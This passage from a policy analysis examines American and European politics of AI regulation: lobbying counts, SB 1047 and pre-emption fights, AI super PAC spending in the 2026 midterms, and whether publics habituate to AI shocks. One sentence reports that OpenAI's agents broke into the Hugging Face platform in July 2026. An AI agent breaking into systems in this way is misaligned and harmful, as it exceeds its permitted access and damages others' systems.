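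The main dispute late in the negotiations was between national governments. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on general-purpose models. Their leaders were a centrist, a Social Democrat and a right-winger respectively, so their alliance is better explained by a wish to protect young AI companies at home, such as France's Mistral, than by party. In Britain, a Conservative government held the Bletchley summit and set up the safety institute, and Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. The two parties shared a concern about the risks but differed over how firm the rules should be.

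These examples concern politicians, whose positions determine which party an issue is associated with, and most are more than two years old. They suggest that Europe's reaction to a later breakthrough will depend more on which countries have AI companies to protect than on which party is in power. Americans divide by party even over European regulation. In March 2025, 54 percent of Democrats trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with a third of Republicans. Only 36 percent of Democrats trusted the US to do so.

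### A shock in a divided country

American opinion now has to be forecast separately for each party. If a later shock again raised concern among Democrats by 15 points but left Republicans unmoved because their leaders played it down, the national total would rise by only about 7 points, half as much as between 2021 and 2023. A wide gap would also open between the parties. If Republican leaders also warned about it, both groups could move together again. Leaders' statements in the first days after a breakthrough therefore matter more than they did in 2023, when few leaders had a position to defend.

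Government action depends even more on who is in office. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterms, but Trump can veto bills until his term ends in January 2029, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The Cato Institute expects the White House to resist broad regulation, but sees room for narrower laws, such as those on data privacy, chatbots and children's safety online. It also expects more action by the states, where legislators introduced over 1,000 AI-related bills in the last two sessions.

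Because an executive order depends on the president's support, the same breakthrough might produce little federal action in 2027 but a great deal in 2029 if the Democrats won the presidency and kept Congress. A law passed by that government could easily become a target for repeal under the next Republican one, as Biden's order did under Trump.

Party conflict can also make action more likely, because it gives politicians a reason to compete over AI. Few politicians in 2023 had reason to fear losing their seats over it. The survey researchers argue in Talking Points Memo that Democrats now have an electoral incentive to put AI regulation on their agenda. Hinojosa won in Texas after promising a moratorium on building data centres. In a state that one party controls, a later shock could lead to stricter laws than any that followed ChatGPT.

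An issue can become less partisan if enough politicians change sides, and the midterms gave Republicans a reason to do so. Abbott had switched within about a year and still lost. If other Republicans conclude that he switched too late, both parties could be competing to restrict data centres by 2028. The parties would then agree on data centres again, but agreement on the pace of AI would probably have to wait until Trump changed his mind or Republicans had another leader.

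## How organised was the AI industry in 2023, and how organised is it now?

AI companies were already lobbying on regulation in 2023, so the fourth condition, that the industry had not yet organised politically against it, is not literally true. Technology companies spent $68 million on lobbying in Washington that year, according to Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025), and they were lobbying on the EU AI Act before ChatGPT came out. Billy Perrigo's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023) reports that OpenAI sent EU officials a white paper in September 2022 arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, and that the European Parliament's text later left out wording OpenAI had objected to. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying in Brussels, describes how large American companies tried to shift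 duties for general-purpose systems onto the businesses that use them.

In public, the leading developers asked for rules. But about a week after his Senate testimony, Altman said in London that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. He took this back within days. Henshall (2024), in *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?*, reports that companies that sounded cooperative in public also tended to argue for permissive or voluntary rules in private in Washington.

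In 2023 the AI industry had lobbyists but no standing, well-funded organisation whose main purpose was to fight AI regulation. The condition that the industry was unorganised therefore held only in this narrower form. Bloomberg Law reported that OpenAI had not lobbied Congress before the fourth quarter of 2023. OpenAI's first in-house lobbyist arrived in October, five months after the Senate hearing, and *AI Lobby Expands* puts the company's lobbying bill for the year at $260,000. In July, Microsoft, Google's parent company Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic announced a joint trade organisation, which Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, thought might be the first true AI lobby. No AI company or executive had yet set up a fund to defeat politicians who wanted to regulate AI.

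### What the lobbying counts measure

OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, counts the organisations that lobby the federal government on AI, while Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for AI regulation, counts the lobbyists. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) gives Public Citizen's latest figures. The OpenSecrets figures come from Henshall, Tech Edition's *AI companies increased federal lobbying in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025) and Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*.

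| Year | Organisations lobbying on AI (OpenSecrets) | Lobbyists working on AI (Public Citizen) | Share of all federal lobbyists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 158 | 1,332 | 11% |
| 2023 | about 450–460 | 2,210 | 17% |
| 2024 | 648 | 3,101 | 24% |
| 2025 | 774 | 3,570 | 26% |

Published OpenSecrets totals for 2023 range from 451 to 460, perhaps because some organisations file late or correct their forms, but the difference is trivial compared with the growth since 2022. Both series were roughly flat from 2020 to 2022, so the rise began in the year of ChatGPT's success.

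An earlier Public Citizen report, *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* (Cheng and Tanglis, 2024), gives much higher numbers for the same years, with 1,552 lobbyists for 2022 and 3,410 for 2023. Those totals count each pairing of a lobbyist with a client, so someone who lobbies for both Apple and Oracle counts twice. Counting each person once, the report found 2,136 for 2023. The 2026 report gives 2,210 because it also searched for data centres. Comparing the older report's 3,410 for 2023 with the newer report's 3,570 for 2025 would hide most of the growth in AI lobbying, because the number of people rose by about 60 percent.

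Tanglis and O'Grady count 1,672 lobbyist-client pairings on AI in 2022 and 6,110 in 2025. More lobbyists worked on AI, and on average each had more AI clients. Dividing the pairings by the number of AI lobbyists gives about 1.3 clients per lobbyist in 2022 and 1.7 in 2025.

But all these figures come from searching disclosure forms for words such as "artificial intelligence", so they measure mentions of AI. A lobbyist who raises AI once in a year of work on hospital payments counts as much as one who works only on AI. Truthout reports that Lockheed Martin listed AI in the same line of a filing as hypersonic missiles and the F-35 fighter. The search also misses people, such as someone who lobbies for a data centre under the heading "energy infrastructure".

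The counts also leave out what each lobbyist asked for. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of the pairings in 2025, and most of the corporate ones came from outside the software industry. A bank that wants permission to use AI in lending may not care whether Congress licenses the largest models. The other 18 percent included unions and civil rights groups, many of which want stricter rules.

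Tanglis and O'Grady's data can't establish their claim that the surge in lobbyists has "effectively throttled federal regulation", because Congress also passed no comprehensive AI law in 2023, when far fewer lobbyists worked on AI. Lobbyist counts are also a poor guide to influence. In May 2023, OpenAI had no one registered to lobby Congress, yet its chief executive was advising senators on how to regulate his industry.

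Some of the growth was a response to government action. Cheng and Tanglis found that the number of lobbyists hired to approach the White House about AI rose from 323 in the first quarter of 2023 to 931 in the fourth, as the administration prepared and issued its executive order. The fourth condition was therefore already weakening during the 2023 episode.

The companies that build the most advanced models have since caught up. Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* reports that OpenAI spent nearly $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025 and Anthropic spent $3.1 million, more than four times its 2024 figure. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) puts all AI lobbying that year at a record $130 million.

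### How companies shape AI policy

Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues studied what companies do with this access in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about *regulatory capture*, in which an industry bends regulation to serve its interests at the public's expense. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten the industry's influence over academic research, and nine its control over information. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to weak regulation or none. The study relied on the experts' beliefs and did not measure whether the industry's influence changed any law.

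Reporting from Washington fits the emphasis on agendas and information. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, an Associated Press article from 2024, describes lobbyists who spent much of their time explaining the technology with slides and briefing papers. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman who works on AI, said they constantly argued that the United States should not copy the EU. Teaching builds trust because the lobbyist isn't asking for a vote. It works for both industry and safety advocates, and one of the people who praised it to the AP was lobbying for the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. But companies have more staff and better access to the technology than universities or charities.

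They can also supply numbers. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions, but a congressional aide with a week to prepare a hearing may have no other figure.

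General research on lobbying suggests that lobbyists are more likely to succeed in stopping laws than in passing them. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, followed 98 issues in Washington for about four years. Policy did not change on most of them, and the side with more money won only slightly more often. The two sides often had roughly equal resources, and the side defending existing policy had the advantage.

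The reason is that American lawmaking has many *veto points*, stages at which one person or body can stop a measure. Supporters have to get a bill past all of them, so opponents can block it by winning at any one.

### SB 1047 and the governor's veto

California's SB 1047 was the first big test of how organised the industry was. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced the bill in February 2024. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, and no existing model clearly met both conditions. Developers of such models would have had to write and follow a safety plan and keep the ability to shut the model down. The state's attorney general could have sued them if they neglected these duties and the model caused a disaster.

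OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government, which had none. Several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes. After Wiener accepted many of them, Anthropic told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

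California's legislature passed SB 1047 despite the opposition, with an early version clearing the state Senate by 32 votes to 1, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He said the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, and could give the public a false sense of security. The veto shows that the bill's opponents needed only the governor on their side to block it, but it does not prove that their lobbying decided the matter, because some experts without a stake in the industry shared his objections.

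A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, also written by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns, but it doesn't require developers to be able to shut a model down. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's. If the industry's opposition had an effect in these states, it was to delay and weaken regulation, not prevent it.

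### The attempts to override state laws

After SB 1047, much of the industry turned to *pre-emption*, in which federal law overrides state law. Companies have a practical reason to want it, since the number of state AI laws is growing quickly. CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law. Hatz and colleagues reported 191 bills and 14 laws for 2023. The two counts may define an AI bill differently, but no plausible difference would explain a rise of that size.

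Pre-emption requires an act of Congress, so the industry had to get past the veto points that usually protect it. It has failed so far. In 2025 the House included a ten-year ban on most state AI regulation in a large budget bill, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The margin overstates the opposition, because even Ted Cruz, the ban's main champion in the Senate, voted for removal once it was clear the ban would lose. A second attempt that year also failed. Quartz reported that technology and AI companies spent $50 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2025.

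President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, proposed a statement that federal rules override state laws such as Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. Neither the order nor the proposed statement is a statute, and Alan Butler, director of the privacy group EPIC, disputes that the president or the agency has the power to displace state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

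Pressure from the executive branch has still had some effect. After Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, the state replaced it in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The new law relies mainly on notices, and EPIC says it drops many important safety and testing requirements. Colorado had already postponed the original law, so the suits may only have sped up its replacement. In Utah, the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, to drop a bill on AI transparency. He withdrew it, then campaigned for the state Senate against AI money and won, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). He plans to bring the bill back. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law that spring, although CCIA had asked him to veto it.

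Congress is now debating the terms on which it would pre-empt state AI laws in exchange for federal rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan in June. Their FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It would bar states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.

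Trahan changed the terms two weeks after the midterms. Her outline of 19 November would make the federal law a *floor*, so stricter state laws would survive and only weaker ones would be overridden. If the federal law required a company to report an incident within 15 days, a state could still demand a report within five. The change would remove most of what the industry wanted from the bill. Obernolte has not agreed to it, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to Politico reporting cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The same month, governors of both parties asked Congress to leave states room to protect consumers, workers and children (PYMNTS, *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*).

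The trade is still possible. In a debate covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Fiefia accepted that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and CCIA's president said that pre-emption was not an end in itself. But they disagreed about which powers the states should keep.

### Two networks in the 2026 elections

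The organised opposition that was missing in 2023 arrived in August 2025. According to Fortune (2025), Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Andreessen Horowitz backed a network called Leading the Future, which planned to spend $100 million on politicians of both parties who favoured AI and to oppose those who wanted to restrain it. The network works through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. By April 2026 it said it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

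It followed the example of Fairshake, a super PAC that cryptocurrency companies had built for the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as raising a very large fund, punishing some opponents and rewarding allies in both parties. If it works, most politicians avoid becoming targets because they have seen what happened to others.

A rival network, Public First, launched a few months later to support candidates who favour stricter rules. The table compares the two networks, using a syndicated report carried by NDTV Profit and, for the Graham race, Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

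| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | Light national rules that override state laws | Stricter safeguards |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million (its own figure) |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 | 10 |
| Alex Bores, New York House primary | About $8 million against him | About $15 million for him |
| Darline Graham, South Carolina Senate race | $4.8 million for her | – |

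Leading the Future won at least 85 percent of its races, and two others had no declared winner when the report appeared. Public First won 59 percent, so Leading the Future seems to have been much more effective.

That comparison is misleading because Leading the Future put much of its money into safe seats. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one group backs 40 candidates who each have a 95 percent chance of winning and 8 who each have a 50 percent chance. It can expect 42 wins even if its money changes nothing. A second group backs 17 candidates who each have a 50 percent chance, so it can expect 8 or 9 wins. If it gets 10, it has done slightly better than expected, despite a much lower win rate than the first group. To judge what the money achieved, we would need to know how each candidate would have done without it.

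Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The networks had put $50.7 million into primaries, in which each party chooses its candidate. Advertising can have more effect in a primary because few people vote and many don't know the candidates. In a safe seat, the winner of the dominant party's primary is almost certain to reach Congress, so money spent on that candidate can also buy goodwill with someone who will soon vote on laws.

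#### The Bores and Graham races

More than 40 percent of the money for primaries, $21.3 million by Sledge's count, went into one contest. Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, lost the Democratic primary in a Manhattan district in June. This was the clearest case of the Fairshake method, and other legislators will have noticed it. But Public First spent nearly twice as much to support Bores as Leading the Future spent to defeat him, and the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. The industry's opponents lost a well-informed ally, though the district's nominee still wants rules for AI.

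Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's AI Act, both won House seats with Public First's help. A legislator who fears that sponsoring an AI bill will end her career therefore has at least two reassuring examples as well as the one frightening one.

In South Carolina, two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million (more than $4.1 million, according to the syndicated report) on Graham, a Republican defending a Senate seat in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". The loss came in a Democratic wave that also took Texas, so the money may have hurt her, helped a little or made no difference (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

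A winning candidate may not support the industry's position either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then supported state AI rules that the network's funders oppose. In Texas it paid about $372,000 for an advertisement that called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". The advertisement did not explicitly mention AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), so voters who liked it were not telling him what to do about AI policy.

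These two networks had a little over $100 million between them, less than some other sources of technology money. Musk alone spent more than $445 million on the elections, and Fairshake spent $166 million. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* cites a New York Times report that Meta had set aside $65 million to elect state officials who favour AI. The two networks still drew a lot of attention, partly because candidates could campaign against their money.

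### An industry on both sides

In 2023 the leading AI companies took broadly similar public positions. By 2026 they were funding opposite sides of the debate over regulation. Anthropic announced in February that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit related to the Public First network. According to WYSU (2026), the company said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while large sums went to groups that oppose regulation. Sledge reports that Anthropic gave the money on condition that none of it went to elections, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million.

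Brockman is one of Leading the Future's biggest donors, but OpenAI itself is not a donor, and in September 2026 Reuters reported that the company was calling for mandatory national safety rules. After the Bores race, many OpenAI employees objected to Brockman's role, and he dropped a planned second gift of $25 million. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The venture capitalist Ron Conway, Leading the Future's only named Democratic donor, also said he would not give again.

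OpenAI may not be on Anthropic's side, even though it has called for national rules. A national law that overrode stricter state laws could leave some companies with fewer duties than they have now, and OpenAI also asked for regulation in 2023 after seeking softer terms from the EU. It is also preparing for state politics. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new hires include Jessica Schumer, a former Obama official and the daughter of the Senate's Democratic leader, for the Northeast, and a Republican policy veteran for the Southeast.

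The split weakens the industry's opposition because a senator who wants strict rules can now cite a leading developer, Anthropic, that is willing to say companies could operate under them. In 2023 the senator had to rely on academics and campaigners for that claim. But Anthropic could benefit if rules it already follows impose costs on its competitors, so its support isn't disinterested evidence that a rule is good.

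### What organised money can block

A broad federal law is the response the industry is best placed to stop. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote. The Democrats will have 56 seats in January 2027, so they will need four Republicans. If the president vetoes the bill, they will need 67 votes, including eleven Republicans, as well as about 31 Republicans in the House. An industry group can therefore stop a bill by keeping a few dozen Republicans opposed, without persuading the public or even most of Congress. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes.

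Organised opposition lowers the chance of a comprehensive law by less than it seems to, because that chance was already low. Congress passed no such law in 2023 either, when no such group existed. Opposition may have more effect on the timing and content of rules. In 2023 officials had months to draft rules before the companies had built up their staff in Washington, whereas after a later breakthrough lobbyists will be there from the first day, probably with amendments ready.

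Industry spending has been much less effective at stopping states from regulating AI. A company can win in one state and lose in another, as the industry did in Colorado and Connecticut. The industry has not obtained a federal law that would settle the matter nationwide. Presidential action still depends mostly on who is in office.

There is little sign that the spending has made people like AI more. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, argues that members of Congress now fear voters more than AI money. He works for a progressive advocacy group, which gives him a reason to say so, but the networks' retreat from contested races suggests that some of the donors' strategists agreed. Political scientists have long argued that business gets its way most easily on issues that few people are watching, and a breakthrough would draw more public attention to AI.

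The opposition could also grow again. Leading the Future ended the election with just over $20 million, and UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that the group intends to spend in the 2028 campaign. Its main donors can replenish the fund with a few donations. A forecast for 2028 therefore depends less on the fund's current balance than on whether the companies would still want the same thing after making a breakthrough themselves.

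## Do people and governments get used to AI shocks?

The fifth condition is that no earlier AI shock of that size had weakened the reaction. AI had surprised people several times before ChatGPT, but usually a much narrower group.

AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, had the largest audience. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the board game Go, by four games to one in Seoul. South Koreans followed the match closely, and within days their government announced a trillion-won AI fund (about $860 million). In countries where few people play Go, the match mostly interested people who followed technology.

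OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the full version because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce misleading or abusive text. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers and technology journalists argued over whether the caution was justified, but few other people noticed. GPT-3 went first to selected developers in 2020, and the public hardly discussed it. The argument in June 2022 over whether Google's LaMDA was sentient reached ordinary newspaper readers, but they couldn't try the chatbot themselves, and the episode had no visible effect on Pew's figures on concern about AI.

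The condition held in a limited form, in that no earlier AI shock had reached the general public of the United States or Europe at the scale of ChatGPT. South Korea is a partial exception, since ChatGPT was arguably its second big AI shock.

It is harder to say whether the 2023 episode has dulled later responses, partly because people use "habituation" for at least four different processes. These have different causes and would affect the response to the next breakthrough differently.

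### A weaker reaction to the same stimulus

In the strict sense, habituation is a simple form of learning. The review *Habituation to pain* quotes the standard definition, a "behavioral response decrement that results from repeated stimulation". The definition excludes weaker responses caused by tired senses or muscles. Someone who hears the same tone every few seconds soon stops reacting to it, although she can still hear it.

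*Learning in Plants*, which is about a plant that folds its leaves when touched, lists researchers' findings on habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. Habituation is faster when the stimulus is weak and when repetitions come close together. It also spreads to similar stimuli. The response recovers after a long pause, and a strong, novel stimulus can also bring it back. The decline is roughly exponential, so most of it comes early. If each repetition halves the response, a response of 100 falls to 50, then 25, then 12.5.

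By analogy, people should get used to minor model releases fastest, since these are frequent and similar. The reaction should return after a few quiet years or with a very different kind of system.

GPT-4 doesn't fit this pattern, because people tweeted about it more in its first days than they had about ChatGPT on average. One possible explanation is the dual-process theory, summarised in *Habituation and sensitization in primary headaches*, in which repetition sets off two opposing processes. Sensitisation, which strengthens the response, can dominate at first, and habituation takes over later. Spring 2023 would then fall in the early stage, when reactions were still growing. However, psychologists disagree about parts of the theory. In *The mechanism of dishabituation*, Steiner and Barry (2014) report that in their earlier experiments a response to a familiar tone returned after a different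 tone, and that this recovery did not depend on sensitisation.

All of this concerns reflexes in individuals. A whole public may not habituate in the same way, because its attention also depends on what editors print and what politicians talk about. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* compares Google searches about 18 hurricanes, six each from before, during and after the COVID-19 pandemic, and finds that interest fell significantly during the pandemic and stayed lower afterwards. The paper attributes this to information overload and political polarisation. But six storms per period is a small sample, and hurricanes differ greatly in the damage they do. If the decline is real, the pandemic may have worn out people's attention. They were not seeing many more hurricanes than before, so the decline is not habituation to hurricanes. If one crisis can reduce attention to another,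 a war or a recession could weaken the reaction to an AI breakthrough as much as earlier AI news could.

### A moving sense of what is normal

People also judge an event against what they have come to expect. When their expectations have risen, they react less strongly, even if the event is larger than anything before it.

The best evidence comes from a study of how people react to unusual weather, *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (2019). Moore, Obradovich and colleagues collected 2.18 billion tweets posted in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they related the number of tweets about the weather to how far the temperature departed from the local average for 1981–1990. They also looked at how unusual temperatures had been in the same week of the previous 15 years. This let them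 compare people who faced equally unusual weather but differed in how often they had experienced it before.

People tweeted more about the weather when temperatures were unusual, but after about five years of the same unusual cold they no longer did. The tweets were best explained by comparing the weather with that of two to eight years earlier, with the most recent of those years counting most. Reactions to humid heat seemed to fade even faster, though that estimate is less precise.

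Moore and colleagues then checked whether the weather still affected people's mood after they had stopped finding it remarkable. They measured the mood of tweets that contained no weather words. Extreme temperatures still made these tweets more negative after five to ten years of exposure.

If people judge new AI systems against those of a few years earlier, their reaction depends on how fast AI is improving rather than on how much it has improved in total. Suppose, for illustration, that AI ability rises by 10 points a year and people compare today's systems with those of three years ago. They always see a gap of 30 points. After twenty years the systems have gained 200 points, but the latest ones seem no more surprising than the early ones did. If progress doubles to 20 points a year, the gap grows to 60 and people are surprised again. On this account, AI could improve a great deal through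 steady progress without another year like 2023, but a sudden breakthrough would still stand out.

The findings on mood suggest that people could talk less about AI and still worry about it, which fits the plateau in Pew's surveys. So pollsters and journalists may get different answers when they ask whether the public still cares.

People can notice record-breaking events even when their sense of what is normal has shifted. In a survey of 1,605 people, *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* found that those who had lived through more record-breaking days in 2022 were more likely to say the daytime heat was worse than in earlier years. The effect was small, less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale for every ten record days, and it did not extend to belief in climate change. Similarly, people might notice that a new AI system is extraordinary without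 changing their minds about whether AI is dangerous.

People's views of which policies are reasonable can also shift, and this can help those who want strict rules. In her 2026 essay *Overton window shift amnesia*, Elmore, who campaigns to pause AI, argues that people quickly forget they ever held a different view. She recalls experts telling her three years earlier that the risk of extinction was too strange an idea for a mass movement, and notes that Mitt Romney, a former Republican presidential candidate, has since called it the country's most urgent priority. She is relying on her own recollection and has picked her examples, but the mechanism is plausible. If people have grown used to hearing proposals for a pause, they may resist the idea less after the next breakthrough than they did in March 2023.

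### Warnings that seem not to come true

In Aesop's fable, the villagers stop responding to the boy who cries wolf because he has been wrong before, not because they have got used to wolves. Researchers call this a *false-alarm effect* and have studied it most closely in tornado warnings. In the United States, about 75 percent of tornado warnings are not followed by a tornado in the warned place and time. This share is called the *false-alarm ratio*.

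Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, they estimated 12 to 29 percent more deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries, other things being equal. They inferred from the casualties that fewer people who heard a warning had taken shelter, but did not observe this directly.

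Surveys that asked people directly have produced conflicting results. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed people within a month of a tornado warning about what they had done. Fewer people had acted to protect themselves in counties with a higher false-alarm ratio, and the odds of acting were about 18 percent lower if the ratio was 10 points higher (assuming the statistical model uses percentage points). Yet people seemed not to know the ratio. About 65 percent rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although most areas had a ratio above 50 percent. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about their result because it is hard to see how people could respond to a ratio they don't perceive.

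Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the southeastern states and found no relation between a county's actual false-alarm ratio for tornado warnings and whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to act. But nearly all of these counties had high ratios, with an average of about 87 percent, and some 30 percent of respondents lived where every recorded warning had been false. With so few low-ratio counties for comparison, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

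Researchers disagree about what the same experiment showed. PreventionWeb describes a University of Washington study as the first evidence that false alarms contribute to people ignoring weather warnings, but Lim and colleagues cite the same researchers for the finding that lowering the false-alarm ratio did not significantly change how many people complied. False alarms probably do make people less likely to respond to tornado warnings, but the effect is smaller than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests.

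Part of the reason may be that people consider who was to blame for a false alarm. Many of Trainor and colleagues' respondents described a false alarm as a reasonable warning about a storm that happened to change course. About 35 percent described it as an unjustified warning, and a few thought forecasters were lying to them.

#### The argument about AI warnings

As early as 2023, some people who took the risk of extinction from AI seriously worried about a false-alarm effect. One of them warned the field that it might have won public attention too early. If dangerous systems were still decades away, the public would reach 2028 having seen the benefits of AI and some ordinary harms but no catastrophe. The alarm of 2023 would then look foolish, and political leaders who had staked their reputations on it would be embarrassed. When the danger did arrive, nobody might want to hear about it again.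 The proposed remedy was to say openly that nobody knew when dangerous systems would arrive, and to cooperate with researchers who studied present harms, because those researchers were likely to be proved right first.

Others replied that AI would keep doing impressive things in the meantime, so few people would conclude that the warnings had been silly. The person they were answering accepted this as a strong objection. A third view was that impressive but apparently harmless systems would make matters worse, because people would enjoy the benefits and count each safe year as evidence against the pessimists.

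Tornado research can't settle this, because a tornado warning expires, and within an hour or so everyone knows whether there was a tornado. The 2023 statement on extinction risk named no date, so a year without a catastrophe can't prove it right or wrong. People will judge it by whether the experts seemed reasonable. GPT-2 most resembles a false alarm, because OpenAI described a particular danger from a particular model and then reported little sign of it nine months later. Even there, a defender can say that the caution was justified at the time, as many people say about a warning for a tornado that turned away.

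Fear of a false-alarm effect can also do harm even when the effect is weak. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) found in ten studies with 5,342 participants that people hesitate to warn about unlikely but very large risks because they expect others to blame them if nothing happens. An expert who signed a letter in 2023 and has been teased about it since may not sign the next one. The public response would then be smaller because there were fewer warnings, even if people were as willing to listen as before.

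Some people dismiss the evidence as well as the warnings. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Leong (2026), in *What should the EA community be doing now*, argued that people could again discuss drastic proposals, as they could for a while after ChatGPT. A commenter replied that people on Reddit called anyone who believed the reports a shill who had fallen for AI marketing. Another said the break-in was the first AI development his mother had ever heard of. These are two people's impressions and don't show what most of the public thought.

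People can suspect marketing without having seen an earlier false alarm if they believe that companies profit from making their systems sound powerful. They may still support regulation. The same commenter described Reddit users as ready to support almost any rule against data centres, so people can doubt what AI can do and also be hostile to the industry.

### Attention that fades as costs become clear

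Public interest can also fade after a single shock, without any repetition or broken promise. The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, called this the *issue-attention cycle*. He argued that most domestic problems leap into prominence, stay there for a short time and then fade, although they are still largely unsolved. The cycle has five stages:

1. The problem exists, but few people pay attention to it.
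2. An event alarms the public, which is confident that society can fix the problem.
3. People realise how much a real solution would cost.
4. Interest gradually declines.
5. The problem gets less attention than at the peak, but usually more than before it was discovered.

The third stage distinguishes the cycle from habituation. According to Simonpoli (2023), people lose their optimism when they see that fundamental change would demand a lot from society. Strict AI rules could, for example, delay products and reduce the US lead over China. When the pause letter came out, nobody had to weigh these drawbacks in deciding on a specific bill, but the governor of California had to when he considered SB 1047 in 2024.

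Downs based the cycle on his observations of environmental policy and did not test it with data. Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested it for the American government in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*. They recorded 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when a federal organisation was created, replaced or abolished, and sorted them by policy area. Almost every area had a clear peak decade. In the environmental field, 67 percent of these changes occurred in the 1970s.

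In five policy areas, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it. That figure is slightly too high. The five areas include education, which by Peters and Hogwood's own count peaked in the last decade of the data, so there was no later period to measure. They leave out housing, where activity after the peak in the 1940s was about the same as before it. Activity did stay above its old level in defence, welfare and some other areas, but not in all of them.

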